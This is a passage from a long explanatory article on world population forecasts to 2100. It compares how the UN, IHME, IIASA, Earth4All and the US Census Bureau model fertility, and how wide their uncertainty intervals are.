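| 1.6 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 2.03 |

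Persistence, meaning how slowly fertility returns to its long-run level, strongly affects the forecast for the next few decades. Unless persistence is very high, the forecast for 2100 depends mostly on the long-run level and little on a country's fertility today.

Alkema and colleagues gave every country the same long-run fertility level, 2.1, and estimated that 90.6 per cent of the gap between a country's TFR and that level remained after each five-year step. Recoveries were therefore slow, with only about 2 per cent of the gap closing each year. Italy had a TFR of 1.38 in 2005–2010. The formula closes a little over half of its gap by 2045–2050 and raises its TFR to about 1.98 by the end of the century, almost exactly the published projection of 1.97. Random disturbances kept outcomes permanently spread around 2.1, with 95 per cent of those in the distant future between 1.68 and 2.52.

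They estimated the persistence from only 52 changes in fertility, all in countries that had already passed the test for phase III. A country has to show two rises to pass, so the model's treatment of low fertility is based mainly on countries where fertility has recovered at least once. Whether other countries will do the same is disputed.

### How a path turns from falling to rising

Each simulated path for a country in phase II has its own end date for the decline. In the version that Alkema and colleagues describe, a path switches to phase III when it first rises after falling to $\Delta_4$, where the decline has nearly stopped. The curve never produces a rise, so the rise always comes from the random term. It becomes more likely as the expected fall gets smaller.

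One path might fall to 1.8 children per woman in 2050 and then start to rise, while another keeps falling until it reaches 1.3 in 2075. Their average is much smoother than either path, so the medium scenario can change gradually even when the paths behind it vary widely and have sharper declines and recoveries.

The table gives the original median forecasts that Alkema and colleagues made for six countries in 2011, when the assumed long-run level was still 2.1 everywhere. These forecasts show how much the two phases interact.

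| Country | TFR, 2005–2010 | Forecast, 2045–2050 | Forecast, 2095–2100 | 80% interval, 2095–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.97 | 1.68–2.26 |
| China | 1.77 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.56–2.22 |
| United States | 2.09 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.84–2.38 |
| India | 2.76 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.28–2.13 |
| Israel | 2.81 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 1.30–2.23 |
| Mozambique | 5.11 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.32–2.41 |

Italy starts with the lowest fertility of the six countries and ends with the second highest. It was already in phase III, so its fertility had ninety years to rise towards 2.1, while most of India's projected paths would reach their lowest point only late in the century. It's hard to believe that this alone will lead Italian women to have more children than Mozambican women in 2100. The final order of the countries depends more on the long-run level of 2.1 than on anything known about Italy or Mozambique.

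The intervals are wider for countries still in phase II because the demographers don't know when the decline will end or how low it will go. China's interval is wider than Italy's for the same reason. Official figures showed that China's steep fertility decline had suddenly stopped about fifteen years earlier, but some demographers doubted those figures and put the true TFR at about 1.5 instead of 1.77.

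### The settings in the 2024 edition

For its 2024 edition, the UN Population Division estimated a separate long-run fertility level for each country. The estimate combines the country's own record with the records of all the places in phase III, as the phase II curves do. A country that has never been in phase III has no such record, so its long-run level depends on the records of the 39 places that have.

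Across those 39, the average TFR in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The average is unweighted, so Luxembourg counts as much as China. Places with fewer than 90,000 people get forecasts but do not influence the forecasts for other places.

The demographers also impose two limits. The world average of the long-run levels can't be higher than 2.1, although a single country's level can. No simulated path can fall below 0.5 children per woman. These limits have little effect on most countries, but the lower one matters for South Korea, where the TFR is already below 0.75. A simulated path there can fall by only about a quarter of a child but can rise by much more. In the original version, the expected fall is also zero once the TFR is below 1, so only chance can take a path lower. Together these rules make some recovery in South Korea almost inevitable in the forecast,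 though the country has not yet had the two consecutive rises that would put it in phase III.

The demographers first generate 250,000 possible curves for the countries in phase II using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that draws sets of parameter values at random but draws those that fit the data well more often. From these curves they simulate 2,000 paths per country, switching each path to the phase III formula when its decline ends. For countries already in phase III, they use that formula from the start.

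### From replacement level to 1.85 and back

Before the UN had this model, its demographers assumed for many years that fertility in most countries would rise or fall to replacement level and stay there. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) points out that this assumption was practical because a two-child family was easy to understand and, if every population eventually stopped growing, the UN didn't have to say which countries would shrink. The demographers began to abandon the assumption after a 1997 meeting on countries with low fertility, most of them in Europe.

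In the 2000 edition, developing countries with between 2.1 and 5 children per woman still had a target of 2.1. At a meeting in March 2002, the UN's demographers proposed lowering it to 1.85, to be reached by 2050. The UN Population Division's *Report of the Expert Group Meeting on Completing the Fertility Transition* gives two reasons. First, fertility had already fallen below replacement in China and in several other parts of East Asia and the Caribbean, so there was no sign that the decline would stop at two children. Second, economic conditions alone did not explain when declines began, which suggested that the idea of having a small family was spreading from country to country.

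The experts at the meeting generally agreed that fertility in these countries would fall below replacement, but disagreed on how soon. Some doubted that all of them would do so by 2050. Others argued that smaller families would free women to take on other roles, which would lower fertility further. Several objected to a single target for such different countries. They also asked the UN to replace its straight-line declines with ones that slowed as fertility approached two children per woman, much as the double-logistic curve does.

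After the change, the UN Population Division projected for the first time, in its 2002 edition, that fertility in most developing countries would fall below replacement level during the century. PRB (2003) reports that the projected world population in 2050 dropped from 9.3 to 8.9 billion. About half of the reduction came from fewer births, and the rest from more deaths, mainly because of HIV.

By the 2008 edition, 1.85 had become the general rule. Raftery and colleagues report that where fertility was falling, the UN's analysts stopped the decline at 1.85 and kept the TFR there. Where it was already lower, they raised it by 0.05 children every five years until it reached 1.85. On that schedule, a country at 1.35 would take fifty years to reach 1.85.

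Sources disagree about the long-run fertility level assumed in the next edition, that of 2010. The UN Population Division's methodology report for 2024 gives 1.85 children per woman for every edition up to and including 2010. But the UN press release for the 2010 edition gives replacement level, both in its text and in its headline, which forecasts a world population of 10 billion if fertility in all countries converges to that level. Alkema, Raftery and their colleagues, some of whom worked at the Population Division, also give replacement level, 2.1, for the model behind that edition.

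In the 2010 edition, average fertility in low-fertility countries rises from 1.6 children per woman in 2005–2010 to 2.0 in 2095–2100, which could not happen if the long-run level were 1.85. The 2024 report is therefore almost certainly wrong about the 2010 edition, though it is right about the 2008 one. Its description also does not fit the 2000 edition, which had a target of 2.1 for many developing countries.

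So the UN went back to replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, at least for one edition. The choice mattered more than it would have earlier. The UN Population Division notes that standard editions before 2010 projected individual countries only to 2050. A slow drift towards 2.1 makes little difference by 2050, but by 2100 it adds two or three generations of children.

The return to 2.1 soon drew criticism. The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu argued in 2012 that there was no good reason to expect such a recovery in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. Statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the UN did, surveys did not show that people wanted more children, and most of the evidence for recovery came from Europe.

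Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept this, but they changed the model to estimate $\mu$ for each country from the data instead of fixing it at 2.1. They kept 2.1 as the upper limit for the world average because critics had only ever called that figure too high. Forecasts stayed much the same for 20 of the 21 countries then in phase III. In Singapore, the only one of the five East Asian economies in that phase, the long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5. This supported the critics, but one country is weak evidence about a region.

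The UN probably adopted country-specific fertility levels in its 2012 edition. The UN Population Division says it updated its fertility method for that edition, and Liu and colleagues report that the software has included the new levels since 2013. According to the 2024 methodology report, editions after 2010 let fertility settle below the earlier level.

Since then the forecasts for low-fertility countries have fallen a lot. When Raftery and colleagues first fitted the new version, the data practically ruled out a world average below 1.6 for the long-run levels. The 2024 edition's average for phase III countries in 2100 is 1.62, close to that limit, and its interval extends well below it. In the 2010 edition, low-fertility countries reached 2.0 children per woman by 2100 in the central projection and 1.5 in the low one. The two groups of countries are not identical, but the UN's central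 forecast is now closer to the 2010 edition's low projection than to its central one. In 2011 those two projections differed by 1.1 billion people in the low-fertility countries alone, with 2.4 billion in 2100 in the central projection and 1.3 billion in the low one.

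## Why do other institutions publish different figures for 2100?

Central projections of the world's population in 2100 range from about 7 to 11 billion. The institutions that publish them start from nearly the same current population, and most use the cohort-component method. They disagree mainly about how many children women will have.

Four organisations besides the UN publish widely quoted figures. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published a full population forecast in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020). *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) updated the fertility part. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near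 Vienna, works with the Wittgenstein Centre on the population projections for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 version. Earth4All, a project of the Club of Rome and several research institutes, published its projections in *People and Planet* (Callegari and Stoknes, 2023). The US Census Bureau makes its own projections for the United States and other countries.

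| Institution | Date | Peak | Population in 2100 | TFR in 2100 | How it projects fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 2021 | — | about 11.1 billion | — | Curves fitted country by country |
| UN | 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | about 1.8 | Statistical model of past fertility |
| IIASA and Wittgenstein Centre | 2023 | 10.1 billion, 2080 | 9.9 billion | moving towards 1.75 | Expert judgement, divided among education groups |
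| IHME | 2020 | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion | 1.66 | Cohort fertility from schooling and contraception |
| IHME update | 2024 | fertility only | fertility only | 1.59 | Cohort fertility from schooling and contraception |
| Earth4All | 2023 | 8.6 billion, about 2050 | about 7 billion | — | Income per person |

According to KC and colleagues, the Census Bureau projected 10.7 billion people for 2100, excluding the United States, which it projected only to 2060. The 11.1 billion in the table includes IIASA's projection of 406 million for the United States. The Bureau's projection is almost identical to the UN's 2022 projection until 2050 and higher afterwards.

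### IHME: schooling and contraception

The UN's model projects fertility using only past fertility. IHME's researchers forecast women's schooling and access to contraception, which they think drive fertility, and calculate family size from those forecasts.

They also forecast cohort fertility first and derive each year's TFR from it. More schooling tends to delay births, and in a model fitted to TFRs, the recovery after such a delay may look like a return to larger families. Vollset and colleagues found that in countries below replacement level, the TFR rose in 29.4 per cent of country-years between 1965 and 2017, but cohort fertility rose in only 13.9 per cent. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' update, the TFR had risen again after falling below replacement in 47 countries and territories, by an average of 0.20 children. Cohort fertility had done so in only 15, by an average of 0.02.

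This is a serious objection to expecting much recovery in low-fertility countries, but completed cohorts can't yet show how many children younger women will have. The last women whose complete families IHME could count were born in 1971.

For women born in year $c$ in country $l$, the 2020 model is

$$F_{l,c} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_{l,c} + s(e_{l,c}) + \eta_{l,c}$$

Here $F$ is the average number of children they have by age 50, and $e$ is their average years of schooling at age 25. The function $s$ is a flexible curve, because an extra year of school may matter more at some levels than at others. The "met need" for contraception, $m$, is the share of women using modern contraception at age 25 among those who are fertile, sexually active and don't want a child now. The last term, $\eta$, is whatever schooling and contraception don't explain.

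These two drivers, schooling and contraception, account for 80.5 per cent of the variation in cohort fertility across countries and over 48 years. That is a close fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in fertility they caused. Both spread along with higher incomes, city life and child survival, so the fit may also reflect the effects of those changes. When Vollset and colleagues added the share of people living in cities, the fit barely improved. That could mean that urbanisation has little effect, or that schooling and contraception already capture its effect.

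To reach 2100, the researchers must also forecast the drivers. They extend each country's past rate of change in schooling and met need for contraception, giving recent years more weight. They treat the unexplained part, $\eta$, as a random walk, so the best guess of its future value is its present one. If women in a country now have more children than the model predicts from their schooling and contraception, the forecast keeps that difference for the rest of the century. Vollset and colleagues call this "a strong assumption". If countries instead moved towards the average, the forecast of world fertility would be even lower.

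The model implies that fertility would settle at only about 1.41 children per woman if every woman had 16 years of schooling and 95 per cent had access to contraception.

### What faster progress would change

Because the drivers are explicit, IHME can change them and run the forecast again. In its slower scenario, every country's schooling and met need for contraception improve at a pace that 85 per cent of countries exceeded between 1990 and 2017, and world population reaches 13.6 billion in 2100 and is still growing. In the faster scenario, they improve at a pace that only 15 per cent of countries exceeded, and the population in 2100 is 7.7 billion. If every country meets the UN's Sustainable Development Goals of universal secondary schooling and universal access to contraception by 2030, the population peaks in 2046 and falls to 6.3 billion by 2100.

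Nearly all of this range comes from countries where schooling and contraception are still far from universal. In Nigeria, the TFR in 2100 is 1.57 if the goals are met and 3.11 in the slower scenario. In China, it is between 1.41 and 1.47 in every scenario.

The 2024 update separates the two goals and shows that faster progress mostly changes when fertility falls. Meeting the schooling goal lowers world fertility in 2050 from 1.83 to 1.65 children per woman, but by 2100 the difference is only 0.03. Meeting the contraception goal lowers it to 1.64 in 2050, and by 2100 the difference is 0.07. In the reference scenario, most countries reach high levels of schooling and contraception later anyway. An earlier fall still reduces the population in 2100, because it leaves fewer mothers in the next generation.

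Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested policies that encourage births. These in effect added 0.2 children per woman in countries where the TFR had fallen below 1.75. That raised world fertility in 2100 from 1.59 to 1.68, still far below replacement.

In *Bayesian projections of total fertility rate conditional on the United Nations sustainable development goals* (2024), the statisticians Liu and Raftery used an approach between those of IHME and the UN. They kept the UN's type of model, with its typical pattern of fertility decline, but let gains in women's schooling and contraceptive use speed up the decline. They then projected fertility, with a range of uncertainty, assuming that countries meet the goals for secondary schooling and family planning by 2030. Unlike a forecast, their projection doesn't account for how likely countries are to meet those goals.

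Universal secondary schooling by 2030 is unlikely. KC and colleagues call it unrealistic for countries where education levels are very low, and the deadline is about four years away.

### IIASA: education groups and expert judgement

IIASA's demographers divide each country's people by schooling as well as by age and sex. The six schooling groups range from no schooling to post-secondary education, and each has its own birth, death and migration rates. Young people move up through the groups until their early thirties and then stay in the same group. In the medium scenario, SSP2, schooling spreads at a pace that follows the average experience of all countries.

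This spread of schooling affects fertility in SSP2 only indirectly. The demographers first set each country's overall TFR by drawing a line from recent data to a value for 2050 based on expert opinion, most of it from a survey in 2010–2011. After 2050, every country's TFR moves slowly towards 1.75, which it reaches in 2200. Once the national rate is set, the demographers divide it among the education groups so that the births in all groups add up to the total that rate implies. The experts had the spread of schooling in mind when they chose their values, but no equation links it to the national TFR.

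This leaves the demographers much discretion, as their assumptions for China show. They put China's TFR at 1.3 in 2020 and 1.1 in 2022. On the advice of the Wittgenstein Centre's fertility experts, they assumed it would rise to 1.2 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050. If it then rises at a constant rate toward 1.75, it will reach about 1.5 in 2100.

In IIASA's scenarios, women's schooling directly affects projected fertility. The demographers assume that once a country's TFR falls to 1.8, the fertility differences between education groups settle at fixed ratios. Women with primary schooling or less have up to 1.42 times as many children as women with post-secondary education. The ratio is 1.35 for lower secondary and 1.14 for upper secondary schooling. If women with post-secondary education have 1.5 children each and women are split equally among the four groups, the average is 1.84. If every woman went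 on to post-secondary education and behaved like the women who already have it, the average would fall to 1.5. They may not behave the same way, however, since women who now stay in education longest may have wanted smaller families to begin with.

The five SSPs combine different paths for schooling, fertility, mortality and migration. SSP1, a storyline of rapid social development, leads to 7.4 billion people in 2100. SSP5 has equally rapid development but more migration, and leads to almost the same total. SSP3, in which school enrolment rates stop improving, leads to 14.5 billion, and SSP4, a storyline of growing inequality, leads to 13.3 billion. The totals differ partly because of schooling and partly because the demographers raise or lower fertility within each education group, by up to 25 per cent, to fit the storyline.

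IIASA's medium figure for 2100 has risen with each edition, from about 9 billion in 2013 to 9.3 billion in 2018 and 9.9 billion in 2023. Africa accounts for most of the change. The 2013 edition projected 2.6 billion people there in 2100, while the 2023 edition projects 3.55 billion. One reason is that Africa already had 6 per cent more people in 2020 than IIASA had projected. Child mortality has also fallen faster than expected, and fertility more slowly. In Egypt, fertility even rose, from 3.0 children per woman in 2008 to 3.5 in 2014. Outside Africa, the projection for Pakistan in 2100 went up by more than half, from 314 to 491 million.

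The next edition could project a higher or lower population. KC and colleagues report that demographers surveyed by Icardi and colleagues in 2023 expected fertility in high-fertility countries to fall more slowly than either the UN or IIASA assumes, which would raise the total. The demographers also thought that very low fertility would probably persist where it already exists, which would lower the total.

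### Earth4All: income

Earth4All's figures come from a simulation that divides the world economy into ten regions. The birth rate in each region depends mainly on income per person and falls as the region gets richer. Income stands in for everything that usually comes with it, including schooling, health care and paid work for women.

In *People and Planet*, Callegari and Stoknes present two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", economies develop much as they have over the past fifty years, and the population peaks at about 8.6 billion around 2050, then falls to about 7 billion by 2100. In "Giant Leap", governments invest heavily in ending poverty, and the population peaks at about 8.5 billion around 2040, then falls to about 6 billion by 2100.

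Income predicts fertility poorly once a country is rich. Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimate that the TFR in 2021 was 2.90 in Israel and 0.82 in South Korea. Kazakhstan was far richer in 2021 than in 1980, yet its TFR was 3.02 in both years.

Earth4All's projections have also been criticised by The Overpopulation Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for smaller populations and so has a stake in showing that low figures are too hopeful. UN figures give an independent reason to doubt Earth4All's projected peak of 8.6 billion. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, and the UN calculates that population momentum alone will add about 1.4 billion by 2054. For growth to stop at 8.6 billion, world fertility would have to fall far below replacement level almost at once.

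IIASA projects a peak similar to Earth4All's only under very favourable assumptions. In its SSP1 scenario, schooling expands quickly, fertility falls quickly, and the population peaks below 8.5 billion in 2050. Earth4All projects nearly the same peak if past trends continue. On IIASA's medium path, the population passes 8.6 billion in about 2031, so population data from the early 2030s can be used to test Earth4All's projection.

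### Where the gap between IHME and the UN comes from

When IHME published its forecast, the UN's latest projections, from 2019, put the world population in 2100 at 10.88 billion. IHME's figure was 2.1 billion lower, almost entirely because it expected fewer births. Between 2017 and 2100, it projected 2.17 billion fewer births than the UN, while its total for deaths differed by only 82 million.

Vollset and colleagues attribute a third of the gap to a faster fall in fertility in sub-Saharan Africa, where they projected 702 million fewer people than the UN. They attribute the other two thirds to the level at which fertility settles in countries that are already below replacement or soon will be. They say the UN expected these countries to converge on about 1.75 children per woman because it had estimated the recovery in fertility only from countries where it had already happened, which left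 out Thailand, Greece, South Korea and Canada. When they refitted the UN's model using every country below replacement level, it gave an average of 1.48.

They also calculate that a difference of 0.1 children per woman in these countries changes the world's population in 2100 by about 528 million. The difference between 1.75 and 1.48 would then account for about 1.4 billion people, or two thirds of the gap.

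The UN has since come closer to IHME, especially on Africa. Its projection for sub-Saharan Africa in 2100 fell from 3.8 billion in the 2019 edition to 3.3 billion in the 2024 edition, compared with 3.1 billion in IHME's 2020 projection. The two world totals now differ by 1.4 billion, and about 1.2 billion of that is outside sub-Saharan Africa. The pace of fertility decline in Africa therefore explains much less of the disagreement than it did in 2020, although it remains a large source of uncertainty in every projection.

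The totals for single countries, in millions of people in 2100, are less orderly.

| Country | UN, 2024 | IIASA, 2023 | IHME, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 1,500 | 1,392 | 1,093 |
| China | 633 | 800 | 732 |
| Nigeria | just under 500 | 697 | 791 |
| Ethiopia | 366 | 283 | 223 |
| Brazil | 164 | 182 | 165 |

IHME has the lowest world total of the three but by far the highest figure for Nigeria, even though it expects Nigerian fertility to fall from 5.1 children per woman in 2017 to 1.7 in 2100. The UN's figure for Nigeria is below IHME's 95 per cent range of 594 million to 1.06 billion. This gap probably has more to do with when the forecasts were made than with their methods. Recent surveys have found lower fertility in Nigeria than demographers had assumed, and the UN's 2024 edition could take more of them into account.

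The figures for China also depend on when each team made its forecast. IHME's 2020 forecast started from a TFR of 1.53 in 2017 and ended at 1.47. By 2024 the UN put China's fertility at around one child per woman. IHME's update expects 1.14 in 2050 and 1.16 in 2100, which would put its forecast of China's population well below 732 million.

IHME and the UN now differ most on South Asia. IHME's 2020 forecast puts India's population in 2100 about 400 million below the UN's figure, with a peak in 2048 instead of the early 2060s. It also projects that Pakistan's fertility will fall from 3.4 to 1.3 children per woman, leaving the country with 248 million people in 2100, about half as many as the UN or IIASA projects. India and Pakistan together account for nearly half of the current gap between IHME's and the UN's world totals.

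### The dispute over IHME's forecast

*Uncertain Population Futures* (2020), by the demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka, questions IHME's assumptions and the plausibility of some of its results for individual countries. Sobotka also co-authored the IIASA projections, so he is an expert on the question but also a competitor of IHME.

Some of IHME's national figures are hard to believe. Latvia's population falls by 78 per cent between 2017 and 2100, while neighbouring Lithuania, with only slightly higher fertility, loses about half. Most of that difference must come from migration. In Samoa, women still have 4.5 children each in 2100, barely fewer than in 2017, and the population grows fivefold. The random walk is a likely cause, since it carries forward the part of fertility that schooling and contraception do not explain. Chad's population grows from 15 to 123 million and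 Niger's from 21 to 185 million. Vollset and colleagues concede that such numbers may be unsustainable in poor countries of the Sahel, and that their model does not account for whether a country can feed its people.

Errors in small countries hardly affect the world total. A more important weakness is that schooling and contraception explain fertility least well in the countries where IHME differs most from the UN. Both vary widely among high-fertility countries and can plausibly account for much of the decline in fertility there. In low-fertility countries, most women already have both, so the remaining differences in family size must have other causes. In IHME's own scenarios for China, for example, even meeting the goals for both changes the TFR in 2100 by only 0.06. Vollset and colleagues call for more research into what determines fertility in such countries.

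They report that when they tested their model on past years they had held back, its errors were smaller than those of the models the UN has used since 2012. They also argue that leaving out causes is no safer, because such a model still assumes those causes will keep changing as they have. The UN acknowledges this assumption. Their refitted version of the UN's model is stronger evidence on the most important point, the long-run fertility level in low-fertility countries. It includes neither schooling nor contraception, yet it also gives a level of about 1.5.

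IHME's 2024 update substantially changed some of the fertility forecasts for 2100 that it had published four years earlier. The forecast for Samoa fell from 4.5 to 2.6 children per woman, for South Korea from 1.24 to 0.82, and for India from 1.29 to 1.04. The forecast for sub-Saharan Africa rose slightly, from 1.73 to 1.82.

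## How uncertain are the figures, and what happens when they are carried past 2100?

IHME's central forecast of 8.8 billion people in 2100 is just below the UN's 95 per cent range of 9.0 to 11.4 billion, and Earth4All's 7 billion is far below it. Either those forecasts are very unlikely to come true or the UN's range is too narrow. To judge which, readers need to know how the UN's demographers calculate the range and what they leave out of it.

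### Variants, storylines and intervals

Forecasters have traditionally shown uncertainty by publishing fixed variants, such as the UN's high and low scenarios. The US National Research Council's *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000) argues that nobody can attach a consistent probability to such a pair. It gives the example of the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections to 2050, in which the highest series combined high fertility with low mortality and high immigration, and the lowest did the reverse. The numbers of working-age and elderly people each varied by more than a quarter either side of the middle series. But they rose and fell together, so the ratio between them varied by only 3 per cent, which made the burden of pensions look almost certain. The US Social Security Administration instead combined high fertility with high mortality, which gave a wide range for the ratio and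 a narrow one for total population.

Storyline scenarios, such as the SSPs, change schooling, births, deaths and migration together, for a stated reason. They have no assigned probabilities, so readers can't tell from IIASA's totals for the five storylines how likely the actual population is to fall between the highest and the lowest.

A prediction interval has a stated probability. The UN's demographers add up the countries' populations in each of their 2,000 simulations and sort the resulting world totals. The 95 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of those totals, and the 80 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 10 per cent. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval of 9.0 to 11.4 billion implies an 80 per cent interval of about 9.4 to 11.0 billion.

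Forecasters can also get probabilities by asking experts. IIASA did this in the 1990s, when its specialists chose high and low values meant to cover about 90 per cent of possible futures. Forecasters can instead measure the errors of past forecasts and assume that future errors will be about as large. The National Research Council warns that experts are often overconfident and that the record of past forecasts is short.

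### Why the interval is narrower than the gap between the variants

On the same bell curve, the standard deviation of the simulated totals is about 0.6 billion. The UN's model therefore practically rules out both the high scenario, which at 14.4 billion is about seven standard deviations above the medium one, and the low scenario, which at just under 7 billion is about five below it.

The high and low variants give a wider range than the simulations because they keep fertility in every country half a child above or below the medium scenario every year. In the simulations, a country's high years partly cancel its low years. The National Research Council reports that, for the United States, the range needed to cover the long-run average of fertility is only about 60 per cent as wide as the range needed to cover single years. Errors also cancel between countries when fertility is higher than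 expected in one and lower in another. How much they cancel depends on how closely the errors are correlated.

A simple example shows the effect. Imagine a world of 20 countries, each with a projected population of 500 million in 2100 and a standard deviation of 100 million. If there are $N$ countries, each with standard deviation $s$, and the correlation between any two countries' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the world total is

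$$N s^2\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

The projected total is 10 billion in every row of the table.

| Correlation between countries' errors | Standard deviation of the world total | 95% interval for the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 billion | 9.1–10.9 billion |
| 0.11 | 0.79 billion | 8.5–11.5 billion |
| 0.46 | 1.40 billion | 7.3–12.7 billion |
| 1 | 2.00 billion | 6.1–13.9 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.11 makes the interval about three quarters wider than independent errors would. Perfect correlation, which the fixed variants assume, makes it more than four times as wide. If the world were divided into thousands of equal countries, independent errors would cancel almost completely, but with a correlation of 0.11 the percentage error in the world total could never fall below about a third of the error for a single country.

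*Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (Fosdick and Raftery, 2012) is the source of the middle two correlations in the table. Fosdick and Raftery looked at how far each country's fertility departed from the UN model's expected value in each five-year period from 1955 to 2010, and whether pairs of countries departed in the same direction. When both countries had a TFR below five, the estimated correlation was 0.11 for pairs with no geographical or colonial link and 0.46 for neighbours in the same UN region. A shared colonial ruler after 1945 added 0.05. The correlations were much weaker when either country had a higher TFR. All of these are correlations between errors in fertility over five years, so the table only illustrates how they might affect a population total.

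Fosdick and Raftery then tested whether allowing for these correlations improved the intervals. They fitted the UN's model to data from 1950 to 1990 and used it to predict average fertility in 22 world regions up to 2010. When they treated countries' errors as independent, the 80 per cent intervals contained the actual figure only 68 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent intervals 89 per cent of the time. When they included the correlations, the shares rose to 75 and 94 per cent. The test slightly favours the version with correlations, because they had estimated the correlations from data that included the test years.

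The effect is larger when a region's people are spread across many countries. Once every country in Eastern Africa has completed its fertility decline, the correlations roughly triple the variance of the region's average fertility and make the interval around that average about 1.7 times as wide. They make little difference in Northern America, because 90 per cent of women there live in the United States.

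The UN Population Division now includes correlations between countries' forecast errors in its simulated fertility paths. Its interval for 2100 therefore already allows for shared errors, as long as these correlations stay about as strong as they were in the past.

### What the interval leaves out

The extent to which countries' forecast errors are correlated could change. Fosdick and Raftery had at most 11 five-year periods of data for any pair of countries, and often far fewer. The National Research Council compared errors in the UN's population forecasts for seven world regions and found a median correlation of 0.29 in forecasts made from 1950 to 1965, but only 0.08 in those made since 1970. If something new changed family life in most countries at once, the forecasts for those countries would all be too high or all too low, and the world total could miss by far more than the interval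 suggests.

Such intervals work under conditions the Council calls "business as usual". Forecasters usually leave out catastrophes such as nuclear war, which is reasonable because plans based on their forecasts would hardly matter after one. Leaving out smaller surprises is harder to justify. The Council lists antibiotics, the famine years of China's Great Leap Forward, the rise in death rates in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and the baby booms after the Second World War. It says it would be surprising if nothing comparable happened in the next 50 or 100 years. Some past shocks are in the data used to fit the model, so the interval allows for similar ones, but not for kinds of shock that haven't occurred since 1950.

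The model itself may also be wrong. The simulations vary each country's long-run fertility level, but all of them estimate it from the 39 places that have already seen fertility recover. When IHME's researchers refitted an earlier version of the model using every country below replacement level, the long-run level fell enough to lower the projected world population in 2100 by about 1.4 billion. That is more than the 1.2 billion between the UN's central figure and either end of its 95 per cent interval, so the debatable choice of which countries to use can matter more than the random variation in the simulations.

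Forecasters disagree about the width of the interval as well as its centre. Vollset and colleagues gave their forecast of 8.8 billion a 95 per cent interval of 6.8 to 11.8 billion, twice as wide as the UN's. The UN's central figure is well within that range, but 8.8 billion falls outside the UN's interval. On the bell curve used above, the UN's model implies about a one in a hundred chance of a population of 8.8 billion or less. That seems far too low for an outcome another experienced team considered most likely.

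The interval also leaves out errors in the starting population and in past death and migration rates, though these have little effect on the world total. Nearly everything missing from the calculation would widen the interval, so 9.0 to 11.4 billion is best read as the range if the model is right.

### From a 30 per cent chance of a peak to 80 per cent

Estimated probabilities for 2100 can change quickly. *World population stabilization unlikely this century* (2014) put the chance that the world's population would peak before 2100 at about 30 per cent. It was written by Gerland, Raftery and colleagues, several of them from the UN Population Division. The UN's 2024 projections put the chance at 80 per cent. The Population Division calls this a "major shift in perspective" and attributes it to unexpectedly fast falls in fertility in some of the largest countries.

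IIASA's demographers had reached the higher figure long before. *Dimensions of global population projections* reports that a 2001 *Nature* article gave an 80 to 90 per cent chance of a peak this century. The article's central projection peaked at 9 billion by 2070 and fell to 8.4 billion by 2100, according to Scientific American's *World Population Will Soar Higher Than Predicted*.

The 2014 estimate has not been shown to be wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can observe yet whether the population will peak before 2100, and one outcome couldn't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

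A large revision doesn't prove bad calibration either. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give each of 100 events a 30 per cent chance, so that about 30 of them happen. At most about 37 of those forecasts could later stand at 80 per cent at the same time, because 80 per cent of any larger number would be more than 30. Many good forecasts could therefore rise that far, but 37 is an upper limit, and such a large change should be less common in the first ten years of an 86-year forecast. The shift counts only slightly against the 2014 model.

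The projected population changed much less than the probability of a peak before 2100. The central figure for 2100 fell from nearly 11 billion to 10.2 billion, which is within the 80 per cent interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion that Gerland and colleagues gave. In both sets of projections, growth is close to zero by the end of the century, so a small change in births can move the peak from just after 2100 to just before it. The probability of a peak before 2150 would probably have changed less.

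Over the decade, the UN's demographers also switched to annual data, allowed for uncertainty about past fertility and began to simulate migration. A prediction interval covers how births might turn out under one model, but not the effect of replacing that model with another. Some of the shift may therefore have come from these changes in method, although the Population Division mentions only fertility in its explanation.

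Judged by today's projections, IIASA was closer than the UN in 2014 on the chance of a peak, but the UN was slightly closer on the total, so the shift does not show that IIASA's model was better all along. IIASA (2014) projected 9.0 billion people for 2100, which was below the UN team's 80 per cent interval. IIASA has since raised its figure to 9.9 billion, and the UN has lowered its own to 10.2 billion. The two teams now agree much more closely on both the peak and the total than they did in 2014. Tom Cassidy, a mathematician at Bucknell University, said in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times that his own research also found a peak before 2100 likely. However, every such model relies on much the same record of births, so their agreement is limited confirmation.

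Nobody has been able to check whether a 75-year interval from this method is wide enough. A proper test of calibration needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Fosdick and Raftery's test used many such forecasts, but it covers only 20 years. The UN's estimates begin in 1950, so they contain just one period as long as the forecast to 2100, and the statisticians already use that period to fit the model.

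### Small differences after 2100

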